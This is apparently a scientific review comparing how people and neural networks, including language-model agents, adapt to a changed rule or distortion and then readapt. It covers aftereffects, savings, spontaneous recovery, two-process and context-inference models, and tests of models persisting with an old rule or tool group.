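A becomes the more likely explanation after four observations. Until then, a network that acts on the more likely explanation keeps applying B's rule and shows a short aftereffect. After that, it can immediately apply everything it knows about A, so recovery time depends on how easy A is to recognize rather than how hard it was to learn.

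The strength of the evidence matters more than how rare switches are. If the switch probability were 0.001, the network would need only one more observation. If each observation favoured A by only 1.5 to 1, it would need twelve in total. Real evidence also sometimes favours the wrong rule. If the rule in force is right on 80% of steps and the other rule is right on the remaining 20%, each observation favours whichever rule was right by four to one. Reaching even odds then takes five or six observations on average.

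This calculation assumes that the network already has a good model of A. The network can't yet make precise predictions for completely new conditions, so the evidence for them builds up more slowly. A network that considers only A and B would have to choose one of them even if neither were right.

### Do language models persist with an old rule?

In a reversal-learning test, a subject learns by trial and error which choice is correct, and the experimenter then swaps the correct and incorrect choices without warning. Perseveration means continuing with the old choice after evidence against it. Every subject should fail the first trial after a swap because it has no evidence of the change yet, so only later trials show whether it adapts.

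Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models four nonsense words, each requiring the answer "left" or "right". Two hidden sets of correct answers, each the reverse of the other, applied at different times. After a switch, a subject who learns each word separately must make a mistake on every word, while one who infers the switch can reverse all four answers after a single mistake.

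Some sessions showed this inference clearly. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% on the first trial after a switch. On the second trial, which used a different word, it rose to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. But Zeng and Wang selected these sessions because accuracy on the second trial was above chance, so the high scores partly reflect the selection. Only 16.2% of sessions with the downloadable base models qualified. Across all sessions with those models, accuracy on the second trial was 45%, slightly below chance.

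Larger models showed inference more often, and training on similar sequences raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. The training sequences used different words and orders, so the models had learned a general way to respond to a switch and could apply it with their weights fixed.

Earlier results appear to conflict on card sorting, a test in which a subject sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was much less accurate than people, and errors from following the previous rule did not become less common as the new rule continued. Both findings may hold, because finding a first rule does not require giving up an old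 one.

Tests with rewards also show rigid behavior. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options that were rewarded equally often. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Staying with one option didn't reduce the expected reward in that test, but it would after a reversal. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested a reversal with Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly toward the newly rewarded option, and in some runs it never switched.

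*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) ran a full A-B-A test with language models that schedule meetings by calling software tools. Three groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Group A worked for 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Each run then split into three versions, with A working again in the first, B still working in the second, and C working for the first time in the third. The models received no warning of the changes, and a failed call returned a bare failure message.

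The table shows results for the next 25 turns, averaged over 16 runs. A turn could count as complete even if some of the model's tool calls failed.

| Model | Turns completed (%): A returns | B continues | C takes over | Calls to the working group (%): A returns | B continues | C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75 | 94 | 66 | 53 | 86 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 80 | 39 | 74 | 70 | 23 |
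| MiMo-V2.5 | 99 | 100 | 60 | 82 | 40 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 98 | 87 | 52 | 52 | 25 |

All four models handled the return of A better than the arrival of C. This looks like savings, but a model that never stopped using A would also do well when A returned, as a frozen network does. Continued use of A probably explains much of MiMo's result. Just before the split, only 41% of its calls went to B, even though B had been the only working group for over 20 turns.

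DeepSeek is a better test because it had mostly switched to B, which received 86% of its calls. When A returned, the share of turns DeepSeek completed was 19 points lower than when B continued, and only 9 points higher than when C took over. Having used A before therefore helped it only a little. In the runs where DeepSeek had clearly settled on B before C took over, it went back mainly to B on every turn where it missed the working group, which is perseveration in the strict sense.

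GPT-5.5 completed nearly every turn by calling the working tool group alongside others that failed, so it rarely missed the right tool but wasted many calls. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same when C was new. But when A returned after B and C, it sent 97% of its calls to A, although this figure comes from only six runs.

The models' full histories stayed in the context throughout, so lost information cannot explain these failures. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, a clearer error message stating that a tool was temporarily unavailable made almost no difference. Telling the models to reuse whichever tool had just worked, and to change groups as soon as one failed, helped those two much more. Ye scored each run by taking the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplying these shares. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14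 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow a change when told how, but did not do so by default.

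## How people adapt to altered vision and movement, and readapt

Psychologists have put people through A-B-A streams since the nineteenth century. A is ordinary vision or movement, and B is vision through distorting glasses or movement while a robot pushes on the hand. A returns when the glasses come off or the robot stops pushing. Researchers usually record what happens right after the return, a measurement that many tests of neural networks leave out.

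"Adaptation" covers several processes in these experiments. Sensory adaptation changes how the world looks, sounds or feels. Sensorimotor adaptation changes the relation between what people perceive and how they move. Over several days, people can also learn new behavior, such as reaching down for a cup that appears to be above them, even if the cup never looks any lower.

### Color, motion and tilt

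After watching a waterfall for a minute, people see the rocks beside it drift upward. After looking at lines that lean left, they see vertical lines lean slightly right. After wearing red glasses, they see the world as slightly green. In each case, the aftereffect is the opposite of the motion, tilt or color they were looking at.

In the usual explanation, a still scene drives neurons that prefer upward motion and neurons that prefer downward motion about equally, so people see no motion. *Spontaneous recovery of motion and face aftereffects* (Mesik, Bao and Engel, 2013) explains that neurons that prefer the direction of a moving pattern respond less and less as it continues. This keeps them below their maximum firing rate, so they can still signal changes. But when the downward motion stops, the neurons that prefer it respond more weakly than usual, so the two groups no longer balance and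 the rocks seem to rise.

### Learning to switch quickly: the red-glasses study

Most experiments of this kind use a single exposure. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, Li, Tregillus and colleagues (2020) tested whether people get better at switching when the same change recurs. Eleven observers wore bright red glasses for five one-hour periods a day over five days, with an hour of normal vision between periods.

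Each morning and afternoon, the observers adjusted a small patch on a screen until it looked yellow with no trace of red or green. Their settings measured color constancy, the degree to which things keep their apparent color when the light reaching the eye changes. Observers with perfect constancy would choose the same screen color with and without the glasses, while those with none would add enough green to fully cancel the glasses' effect.

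When the observers first put the glasses on, they immediately had about 68% of perfect constancy, presumably because vision always makes some fast corrections. By the fifth day, they immediately had over 80%. The redness also faded gradually during each hour, but the rate did not change over the five days. The observers had therefore learned to start closer to constancy rather than to adjust faster. This fits the definition of savings only loosely, since most of the benefit was there as soon as B began.

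About a month later, the observers still had about 66% of their improvement. Some had hardly improved at all, but those who had improved most by the fifth day tended to keep the most.

The return to normal vision changed much less. The green aftereffect seemed to shrink over the five days, but this could be due to chance, and the aftereffect faded at the same rate every day. Li and colleagues suggest that people may already be good at readjusting to natural light, which would leave little room for improvement. Their results are much stronger evidence for people learning to enter B quickly than for learning to leave it quickly.

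Each morning, before putting the red glasses on, observers chose a slightly greener yellow than the day before. This was unexpected, because adaptation left over from the glasses would have made their choice redder. The researchers speculate that the observers had adapted to the green aftereffect, which they experienced several times a day.

Earlier results were mixed. In one study, five days of wearing yellow filters produced little change in adaptation. In another, long-term wearers of red or green lenses adapted to them faster than newcomers did. Li and colleagues used a stronger color, more frequent switches and a fully lit room in which observers could easily tell whether the glasses were on. Any of these might explain their clearer result. But their study had no comparison group, and one of the observers was an author.

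### Prisms and force fields

A wedge prism shifts everything a person sees to one side. If it shifts the view 10° to the right, the wearer at first points too far right. The error shrinks over a few dozen attempts. When the prism comes off, the wearer overcorrects and points too far left, an error called the aftereffect.

The aftereffect helps distinguish adaptation from deliberate strategy. A person who deliberately aims 10° to the left can stop as soon as the prism comes off. If they then try to point straight at the target and still miss, something other than their strategy must have changed.

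Many laboratories now use a cursor on a screen instead of a prism, and rotate the cursor's path relative to the hand's so that a straight push forward moves the cursor at an angle. Others use a robot arm that pushes the hand sideways as it reaches. In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) made the sideways force proportional to the hand's speed, at 13 newtons for each metre per second. People gradually learn to push back by the right amount, and when the robot stops pushing, their hands swerve the other way.

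This learning depends heavily on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. People with damage there adapt to prisms and forces much more slowly, or not at all.

### Inverting goggles

Goggles that turn the view upside down create a far larger change. In *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* (1897), the American psychologist George Stratton described testing this on himself. Over eight days, he covered one eye and looked with the other through lenses that turned the image upside down and swapped left and right. At first, nearly every movement went wrong. By the end, he could get around and handle objects fairly easily.

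When Stratton removed the lenses, he recognized the old arrangement at once, and the world did not look upside down. It still seemed bewildering for several hours. The clearest aftereffect was in his behavior, as he sometimes began to reach with the wrong hand.

Researchers still dispute whether the world comes to look upright through inverting goggles. Stratton's reports were ambiguous. Things seemed upright to him when he felt his body was where the lenses showed it, and inverted when he thought of his body in its old position. In the mid-twentieth century, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler at the University of Innsbruck had people wear inverting goggles for days at a time. Kohler reported that some of them eventually saw the world upright.

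Linden, Kallenbach and colleagues (1999) challenged the claim that people wearing inverting goggles come to see upright again in *The Myth of Upright Vision*. Four people wore the goggles for six to ten days. They quickly learned to move well, but none reported that upright vision had returned. A test with shaded shapes supported their reports. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a hollow. The wearers continued to judge such shapes according to the inverted image. Brain scans also showed no reorganization of the map of the visual field in the early visual areas.

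Results from four people cannot rule out that some wearers regain upright vision, and the earlier reports may have meant different things by "upright". A wearer might mean that the scene looks as it did before, that it no longer feels strange, or that it agrees with the felt position of the body. Skilled movement is compatible with all three, so it does not show which one a wearer means.

### A fast process and a slow one

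To explain how people readapt, Smith and colleagues proposed that two processes learn from the same error at different speeds. The fast one learns a lot from each error but soon forgets it, while the slow one learns little but retains it well. If d is the disturbance and x is the person's total correction, the error is e = d − x. After each movement, the two processes change as follows:

fast ← 0.59 × fast + 0.21 × e

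slow ← 0.992 × slow + 0.02 × e

and x is the sum of the two. In each line, the first number is the share retained and the second is the share of the error learned. The rates come from fitting the model to the force-field experiment described below. Those of the fast process are rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.35 for its learning rate.

If the disturbance stays at 1 for a long time, each process stops changing once it forgets as much as it learns on every trial. For the slow process, 0.008 × slow = 0.02 × e, so slow = 2.5e. For the fast process, 0.41 × fast = 0.21 × e, so fast = 0.51e. Since e = 1 − x, the output x settles near 0.75, with 0.62 from the slow process and 0.13 from the fast one.

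When the disturbance disappears, the person still produces a correction of 0.75, so the first movement has an error of 0.75 in the opposite direction. After that trial, the output falls to about 0.52, mostly because the fast process swings from 0.13 to −0.08. The output reaches 0.36 by the fifth trial but takes about 60 more trials to fall below 0.1, because the slow process loses its learned correction gradually. People's aftereffects should therefore shrink quickly at first and then more slowly.

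A running average like the one in batch normalization is a model of the same type with only one process. It has an aftereffect but no savings, because once its one number returns to zero, it has no record of B.

With two processes, the output can be zero even when neither process is. The experimenter can show this by reversing the disturbance until the person's output returns to zero. The table shows the model over four trials with a disturbance of −1, then over a period in which the error is always zero.

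| Stage | Slow | Fast | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After long training with a disturbance of 1 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After 4 trials with a disturbance of −1 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| After 1 trial with zero error | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 3 such trials | 0.49 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| After 8 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| After 50 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

After four reversed trials, the person seems to have lost the original adaptation, but most of it remains in the slow process, cancelled by an opposite response in the fast one. This explains savings, which is faster relearning of an earlier adaptation. If the original disturbance returns at this point, the model's output reaches 0.5 on the second trial, compared with the 22nd during first learning.

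The model also explains why people learn a disturbance more slowly if they have just learned its opposite, an effect called anterograde interference. The slow process is still adapted to the earlier disturbance, so it initially biases their movements in the wrong direction.

### Adaptation that comes back by itself

The lower rows of the table show the model's prediction that the original correction will reappear if a person makes no errors after the reversed trials, even though there is nothing new to learn. The fast process forgets its opposite response within a few trials, so the slow process's correction shows again. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, and had already seen something similar in animals whose conditioned responses returned after extinction.

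Smith and colleagues tested this with 14 people. The participants learned to reach against a sideways force, then faced the opposite force for 15 trials. After that, the robot confined the hand to a straight channel, which kept the error near zero whatever the person did. Sensors in the robot measured how hard the person pushed sideways.

At first, the participants pushed with no net force or slightly in the direction they had learned last. Over the next 10 to 20 trials, they began to push again as they had learned to in the first force field, and this response then slowly faded. This happened in both groups of seven, who had learned the two forces in opposite orders. With 15 reversed trials, as in the experiment, the fitted rates give an output that starts at −0.17 and peaks at 0.24.

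These results rule out a single process with fixed rates, but they do not show where the two processes are in the brain. The slow process could learn from the fast one instead of directly from the error, and behavior would be the same.

Jang, Shadmehr and Albert (2023), in *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, found spontaneous recovery in 16 people using a mouse or trackpad at home. The participants learned to compensate for a rotated cursor, then for the opposite rotation, until their movements were nearly straight again. The researchers then hid the cursor and told them to aim directly at the target, and their hands drifted back toward the first correction. This suggests that part of the fast process was a deliberate strategy that participants could drop when asked, while the slower adaptation was outside their control.

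### Spontaneous recovery in vision

Mesik and colleagues found the same pattern in the motion aftereffect. Seven people watched stripes move left for ten minutes, after which still displays seemed to move right. The stripes then moved right until the illusion reversed, which took about 30 seconds. But as the participants kept watching a still display, all seven soon saw the original illusion again.

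This result has a simpler explanation than a fast and a slow process. The ten minutes of leftward motion could have tired one group of neurons for a long time, while the 30 seconds of rightward motion tired another group briefly. When the second group recovered, the effect of the first group's fatigue would reappear.

To avoid this problem, a second experiment kept the direction of motion the same and varied how many dots moved together. Watching 90% of the dots move together for ten minutes made weaker motion harder to see. A shorter period with only 5% removed this effect. When the participants then watched displays with 25% of the dots moving together, 18.7% of the original effect returned on average. The recovery was reliable in each of the three participants, although two were authors. Mesik and colleagues also report spontaneous recovery for faces, where looking at a distorted face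 makes a normal one look distorted in the opposite way.

### Context inference as a rival explanation

In the two-process model, a person's response changes only when the processes learn or forget. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, argue that it can also change when the person's beliefs about the situation do. In their model, called COIN (for contextual inference), people keep a separate memory for each set of conditions, or context. On every movement, the model does the following:

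1. It calculates how likely each known context is, and how likely a new one is, from what has happened so far and any visible cue.
2. It averages the corrections stored for these contexts, weighting each by its probability, and uses the result as the output.
3. After the movement, it revises the probabilities in light of what happened.
4. It updates every memory in proportion to the revised probability of its context, and creates a new memory if none of the known contexts fits.

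The second step allows behavior to change while the memories stay the same. For example, suppose someone has a memory of 0 for normal reaching, 0.8 for a push to the left and −0.6 for a push to the right. Just after a series of rightward pushes, the person might give these contexts probabilities of 10%, 35% and 55%. The output is then 0.35 × 0.8 − 0.55 × 0.6 = −0.05. If the probabilities become 20%, 70% and 10%, the same memories produce an output of 0.50. Heald and colleagues call this "apparent learning", and they call changes to the memories themselves "proper learning".

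According to COIN, spontaneous recovery occurs because participants have spent far more trials in the first force field than in the second. When the channel removes the errors that would show which field is present, the first soon seems more likely. The memory for it is largely intact, so the old response returns.

Savings have a similar explanation. After first encountering B, people consider it more likely, so they use their memory of it sooner when it returns. COIN reproduced published results on savings and interference with settings fitted to 40 people in other experiments. In these simulations, the rate at which each memory changed did not cause the faster or slower adaptation.

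### Findings that separate the two explanations

Both models predict spontaneous recovery, so observing it doesn't distinguish them. Heald and colleagues designed a version of the experiment that could. Eight people completed 125 trials with one force and 15 with the opposite one, followed by a long series of channel trials. On the third and fourth of these, the channel disappeared and the first force returned. If people infer contexts, they should conclude from those two trials that the first force is back and go on resisting it for a long time. The two-process model predicts that this resistance will soon fade, because two trials mostly affect the fast process, which retains little of what is learned.

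The participants' response was strong and lasted until the end of the experiment, nearly 150 trials later. With Smith and colleagues' fitted rates, the two-process model's output would reach 0.48 after the two trials but fall to 0.29 within the next five. Refitting the rates to each participant or adding more processes did not remove the mismatch. COIN fitted better overall, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters, but it did so for only six of the eight participants, both in this experiment and in the one on ordinary spontaneous recovery.

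Savings after a long interval are also hard to explain with the two-process model. Berniker and Kording (2011), in *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances*, point out that people relearn quickly even after a long period of normal movement, or on another day. With Smith and colleagues' rates, the hidden adaptation halves about every 33 normal trials, so less than 2% would remain after 200. Even slower processes might preserve it for longer, and Smith and colleagues expected some to exist. Berniker and Kording instead propose that people separate changes in their own bodies from changes in the world. In their account, people stop using an estimate of the world when it seems irrelevant, which protects it from being unlearned.

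In a third test, Heald and colleagues trained 24 people in two contexts, each with its own visible cue and its own force. They then measured how much a single trial changed the memory for the first context. The change was largest when both the cue and the force belonged to that context, smallest when neither did, and in between when only one did. Before training, these cases did not differ significantly. The basic two-process model has no contexts, so it cannot produce this pattern.

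COIN could also explain why people lose their adaptation more slowly after a gradual change than after an abrupt one. In this model, a sudden force produces errors that don't fit any existing memory, so the learner creates a new memory and leaves the memory of normal movement unchanged. A force that builds up slowly never produces such errors, so the learner alters the existing memory. An abrupt switch to B should therefore do less harm after the return than a gradual one, provided that people notice the return.

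### The limits of context inference

How well people tell contexts apart depends on the cue. If a color indicates which of two opposite disturbances is coming, they usually confuse the two. Avraham, Taylor and colleagues (2022) recount in *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* that some interference remains just after each switch even after ten days of training. In their own experiment, a tone or a light signaled people to start moving, and one of the two always came with a cursor error. The cue shifted the direction of the next reach by only about 1°, compared with total adaptation of about 15°. Cues that are part of the movement itself, such as where the hand goes next, work much better.

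Context inference should also be slower when the evidence is weak. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023), in *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, simulated a simplified version of COIN. With a reliable cue, the simulated learners switched back to normal movement almost at once. Without one, they took longer, and when their perception was also noisy, some missed the switch. The same reasoning explains why people switch less reliably between small disturbances than large ones, since small ones are harder to tell apart from noise.

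More recent experiments suggest that both kinds of explanation may be right, each about a different part of the system. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates two forms of learning that occur without a deliberate strategy. Implicit aiming affects which movement a person chooses, while implicit recalibration adjusts how the person carries it out.

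To isolate implicit aiming, researchers showed the cursor 1.5 seconds late, which suppresses recalibration, and gave people too little time to plan a strategy. To isolate recalibration, they made the cursor miss the target by a fixed angle however the hand moved, and told people to ignore the cursor. Each group adapted to the disturbance, returned to normal conditions, and then faced the same disturbance again. Implicit aiming showed savings, but recalibration was weaker the second time.

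Implicit aiming and recalibration also responded differently to one-minute breaks during training. Implicit aiming fell by 35% after the first break but only about 15% after later ones, as COIN predicts if people become surer of the new context with practice. Recalibration fell by about 4° after every break. A model of the cerebellum with one layer whose learning decays quickly and another that is more stable, but no contexts, reproduced this consistent loss and the weaker relearning. The comparison is incomplete because COIN cannot meaningfully simulate the condition in which the cursor does not follow the hand.

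The distinction between deliberate strategy and adaptation without it matters for savings over long periods. Jang and colleagues compared 25 newcomers with 10 people who had done a cursor-rotation experiment more than six months earlier. The experienced group adapted more, and the whole advantage came from deliberate strategy. Their adaptation without strategy was nearly 50% smaller than the newcomers', perhaps because the strategy removed the errors that would have driven it. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed. Even so, people can apparently recover a useful response after months without keeping any trace of it in their everyday movement.

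### Neurons that regain their former responses

Recovered behavior does not show whether the brain has returned to its earlier state, because a different set of neurons might produce the same behavior. In *Cell-specific restoration of stimulus preference after monocular deprivation in the visual cortex*, Rose, Jaepel and colleagues (2016) put adult mice through an A-B-A sequence by closing one eye for a time and then reopening it. New fluorescent indicators let them record the same individual neurons repeatedly over about two months.

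Around two-thirds of the neurons that normally responded to the closed eye began to respond to the other eye, according to Nautilus' *Stable Perception in the Adult Brain*, first published by the Max Planck Society. These neurons returned to their original responses when the eye reopened, and the same neurons changed again when the researchers closed it a second time.

The researchers had expected recovery to involve different neurons and new connections. The return of the same cells suggests that some connections stayed in place throughout and guided the others back. Theorists had already proposed such "backbone" connections, but the experiment did not identify them. The account does not report whether the second change was faster than the first, so these results show restoration rather than savings.

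The remaining third of the neurons either did not change or changed in ways that existing theories could not explain. The mice were adults, so these results do not contradict the critical period found in young kittens. The adult visual cortex seems able to make a large temporary change and then reverse it, cell by cell, once normal input returns.

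## Where networks and people agree and differ

People and networks can both show aftereffects and savings. These similarities don't show that they adapt in the same way, because very different mechanisms can produce the same error, and few experiments have put both through the same sequence.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of people and networks has to give both the same distortion, comparable prior experience and the same feedback. It also has to test both after the distortion ends, because an aftereffect can only be measured then. No published comparison seems to meet all four conditions.

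Prior experience is the hardest condition to match. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) note in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that people have a lifetime of visual experience, while a network has usually been trained only on images for one task. Viewing time is also hard to match, because a network without memory gives the same answer however long an image stays on the screen. Such mismatches can create false differences. When Funke and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of object recognition under more equal conditions, the reported gap between people and networks disappeared.

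Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, matched the learning conditions for people and networks unusually well. They taught 12 people and six types of network to sort unfamiliar computer-generated objects into three categories. Both groups went through the same 36 training images six times, received the correct answers, and took tests on new images without feedback. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet as a rough substitute for people's knowledge of ordinary objects.

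The networks learned from about as few examples as people did, but they improved on the training images before they improved on new ones, while people's learning applied to new images immediately. The researchers excluded five of the 12 people for showing no clear sign of learning, so the human results describe only successful learners. The experiment included no distortion and no return to earlier conditions.

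Zeng and Wang's reversal test comes closer to an A-B-A comparison. People and language models had to notice the same switch in all the correct answers, and they received the same feedback. Because there were only two sets of answers, any second switch would restore the original set. But the test changes the answers rather than distorting the inputs, and the models' prior experience was very different from a person's.

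### Distorted images test tolerance

The best-known comparisons use distorted photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports 82,880 human responses to images with 12 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and rotation. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The people were about as accurate as three leading networks of the time on greyscale images, but more accurate on most other distortions, often by a wide margin.

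Networks and people also made different mistakes. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every image "bottle", while people spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories. That network was not adapting, so a network can strongly favour one class before any label-free training that might amplify the bias.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks directly on distorted images. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the improvement rarely carried over to other distortions. They also trained two more networks on eight types of image, leaving out one type of noise. On that noise, the two networks scored only 11% to 14%, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it.

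More recent work finds that networks and people still make different mistakes. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured how lopsided the confusion between two classes is. For example, if a network calls 20% of bears "dog" but 6% of dogs "bear", the imbalance is 0.14.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
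| Share of class pairs with any imbalance | 71% | 54% |
| Average imbalance in those pairs | 0.042 | 0.141 |

People therefore had many slight imbalances, while the networks had fewer but stronger ones. The table uses the 2018 responses and networks, but Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 newer designs, including vision transformers. Every family they tested had more lopsided errors overall than people did.

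Training on distorted images reduced the average imbalance to 0.030 or below, and only 50% to 58% of class pairs had any imbalance, however small. That percentage may be low partly because these networks were more accurate than people, so they made fewer mistakes in which an imbalance could appear.

Both studies measure tolerance of a distortion, not readaptation after it ends. The networks were frozen during the tests, so their expected accuracy on clear images would be the same before and after. People might have shown an aftereffect, but the experiments did not test for one.

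### Suppression from a unit's own recent activity

In *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020) built a network that has aftereffects. They took AlexNet, a pretrained image classifier, and made each unit below the output layer respond less if it had recently been active, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

Each unit has a state s, which is a running average of its own response r:

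sₜ = αsₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)rₜ₋₁

rₜ = max(0, b + W·xₜ − βsₜ)

Here xₜ is the unit's input, W its weights and b a constant. The number α sets how slowly the state changes, and β sets how strongly it suppresses the response. Vinken and colleagues used α = 0.96 and β = 0.7 for every unit and did not fit these values to the biological data.

Suppose b + W·x stays at 1. The unit's response starts at 1 and falls toward 1/(1 + β), or 0.59, getting halfway there in about 10 steps. When the input stops, the suppression halves about every 17 steps. If the same input returns 10 steps later, the unit responds with 0.73 instead of 1.

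To test for an aftereffect, Vinken and colleagues used faces that ranged from average male to average female. They trained a simple classifier to identify a face's gender from the network's activity before adaptation, then left it unchanged. The network processed a male face for 100 steps, followed by a 10-step gap. In the last layer before the output, a face only about 20% of the way from male to female was then classified as neutral. A truly neutral face would therefore be classified as female, just as it looks female to people who have been looking at a male face.

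Adapting to a neutral face did not move the boundary, which also matches human perception. The network became better at distinguishing faces similar to the one it had adapted to, as people do.

The network also reproduced several findings from recordings of neurons. Its units responded less to repeated images and more to a rare image than to a common one. In deeper layers, some units responded more strongly after adaptation because the units that normally inhibited them had become less active. Others changed which face they responded to most. Researchers had often attributed the last two effects to recurrent connections, which feed a layer's activity back into itself, but this network has none.

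The network only partly matched the monkey neurons. It lacked their second peak of activity, and its responses to new and repeated faces differed by less (0.07, compared with 0.11 in the neurons, on a scale where the peak response is 1).

These results show that suppression is enough to produce the effects, but not that ordinary trained networks behave this way. The researchers added the suppression by hand after training. Without it, AlexNet's output depends only on the current image, so it has no aftereffect. The shift in perceived gender also depends on the classifier staying fixed, since retraining it on the adapted activity might remove the shift.

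Training can strengthen suppression if suppression improves performance on the task. In a second experiment, a smaller network received a pattern of noise, then a blank, then a drawing hidden in the same noise. The designers supplied the state s but started β at zero, so there was no suppression at first. Training on 500,000 labelled drawings produced strong suppression in the first two layers, and accuracy reached 97.9%, compared with 74.8% for a network without the state.

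Fifteen people took a similar test. They recognized 59.7% of the drawings without seeing the noise first, and about 9 percentage points more after seeing it. Seeing the noise first helped both people and networks, but the two groups' scores can't be compared directly because the networks had practiced extensively.

### Recurrent connections can reverse the illusion

Vinken and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, without the suppression state, on the hidden drawings. It was as accurate as the network with suppression on the kind of noise used in training. With a different kind of noise, or when all the noise was shifted in brightness, its accuracy fell sharply, while the network with suppression remained accurate. This difference remained when the two networks had equal numbers of parameters.

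In people, recurrent connections may produce an aftereffect of their own. *Short-Term Attractive Tilt Aftereffects Predicted by a Recurrent Network Model* (Quiroga, Morris and Krekelberg, 2019) simulates 256 neurons in the visual cortex, each preferring lines at a particular angle. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, so a tilted line produces activity that peaks in the neurons preferring its angle. When the line changes from 20° to 0°, the peak takes several hundred milliseconds to move, even though each neuron responds within about 8 milliseconds. While the peak is moving, the new line appears to lean toward the old one.

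This is the opposite of the usual tilt aftereffect, in which the new line appears to lean away from the earlier one. The usual effect appeared when the researchers added strong suppression to the model, as would build up over seconds of viewing.

Quiroga and colleagues tested the prediction on eight people. They showed the first pattern for only 200 milliseconds and changed its angle at random on every trial, so suppression had little chance to build up. The pattern was also too fine for people to make out its angle reliably, so they were unlikely to report it by mistake.

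When the second pattern lasted 50 milliseconds, it appeared to lean toward the first. Its apparent angle differed by 3.9° depending on which way the first pattern was tilted. The effect was statistically clear in four of the eight people, and it disappeared when the second pattern lasted 100 milliseconds or more. This supports the idea that people have two tilt aftereffects, one caused by recurrent activity, which dominates after a brief exposure, and one caused by suppression, which dominates after a long exposure.

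### Networks that learn to move an arm

Suppression and recurrent activity fade without any change in the weights. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi and colleagues (2026) trained 40 recurrent networks to control a simulated arm with six muscles. The networks first learned normal reaching, then practised against a sideways force, without it, and against it again. They received no signal showing whether the force was on, and only their recurrent weights changed.

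When the force stopped, the simulated hands swerved the opposite way, as people's do. After 10,000 further training batches without the force, their paths were within 0.1 mm of the original ones. But when the force returned, the errors started smaller than on the first exposure and shrank faster, an effect called savings. Earlier practice against the opposite force gave no such advantage and made the first errors larger, so the benefit was specific to the force the networks had learned.

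Larger networks showed savings more often. About 80% of networks with 256 units did, while those with fewer than 32 were close to chance. The researchers suggest that a larger network has more room to keep traces of the force without disturbing normal reaching.

Shahbazi and colleagues found such a trace in the networks' activity just before each movement. The average activity shifted while the networks learned the force and did not shift all the way back afterward. Earlier recordings from monkeys had shown a similar trace. To test whether the trace caused the savings, the researchers altered this activity directly. Pushing it further in the direction of the trace reduced the errors when the force returned, while pushing it the other way increased them and could eliminate the savings.

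However, a trace does not always predict savings. *Neural signatures of motor memories emerge in neural network models* describes a similar A-B-A simulation in which the size of the shift was unrelated to what the networks remembered. A reviewer suggested that this was because the simulated task, in which brain activity moves a cursor, differs from reaching against a force.

The networks resemble people less closely in how they learn. They trained on 3,200 batches in each period with the force, while Heald and colleagues' participants learned a force in 125 reaches. The networks also had no deliberate strategy, and when people adapt without one, they often learn more slowly the second time. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that interference from the period without the force may hide the brain's capacity for savings. One reviewer of their paper added that different disturbances may produce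 different kinds of savings, some involving brain regions that the model leaves out.

Spontaneous recovery could distinguish people from networks more clearly. In people, an old response can reappear while the error stays near zero. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only in response to error, so with zero error the network's behavior should stay the same. But Hinton and Plaut's fast weights decay whether or not there is an error, which could let the older learning in the slow weights affect behavior again.

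### The effects side by side

In the table, "shown" means an experiment or simulation measured the effect, "predicted" means the effect follows from a formula or model, and "not found" means there is no clear evidence for it.

| Effect | People | Running averages | Weight updates | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftereffect | Shown | Predicted for batch normalization, shown for added suppression | Shown | Shown |
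| Savings | Shown | Not found | Shown | Predicted, with weak evidence |
| Spontaneous recovery | Shown | Not found | Predicted only with fast and slow weights | Predicted if the model infers contexts |
| Faster switching with repetition | Shown for entering B, unclear for the return | Not found | Not found | Shown after extra training |
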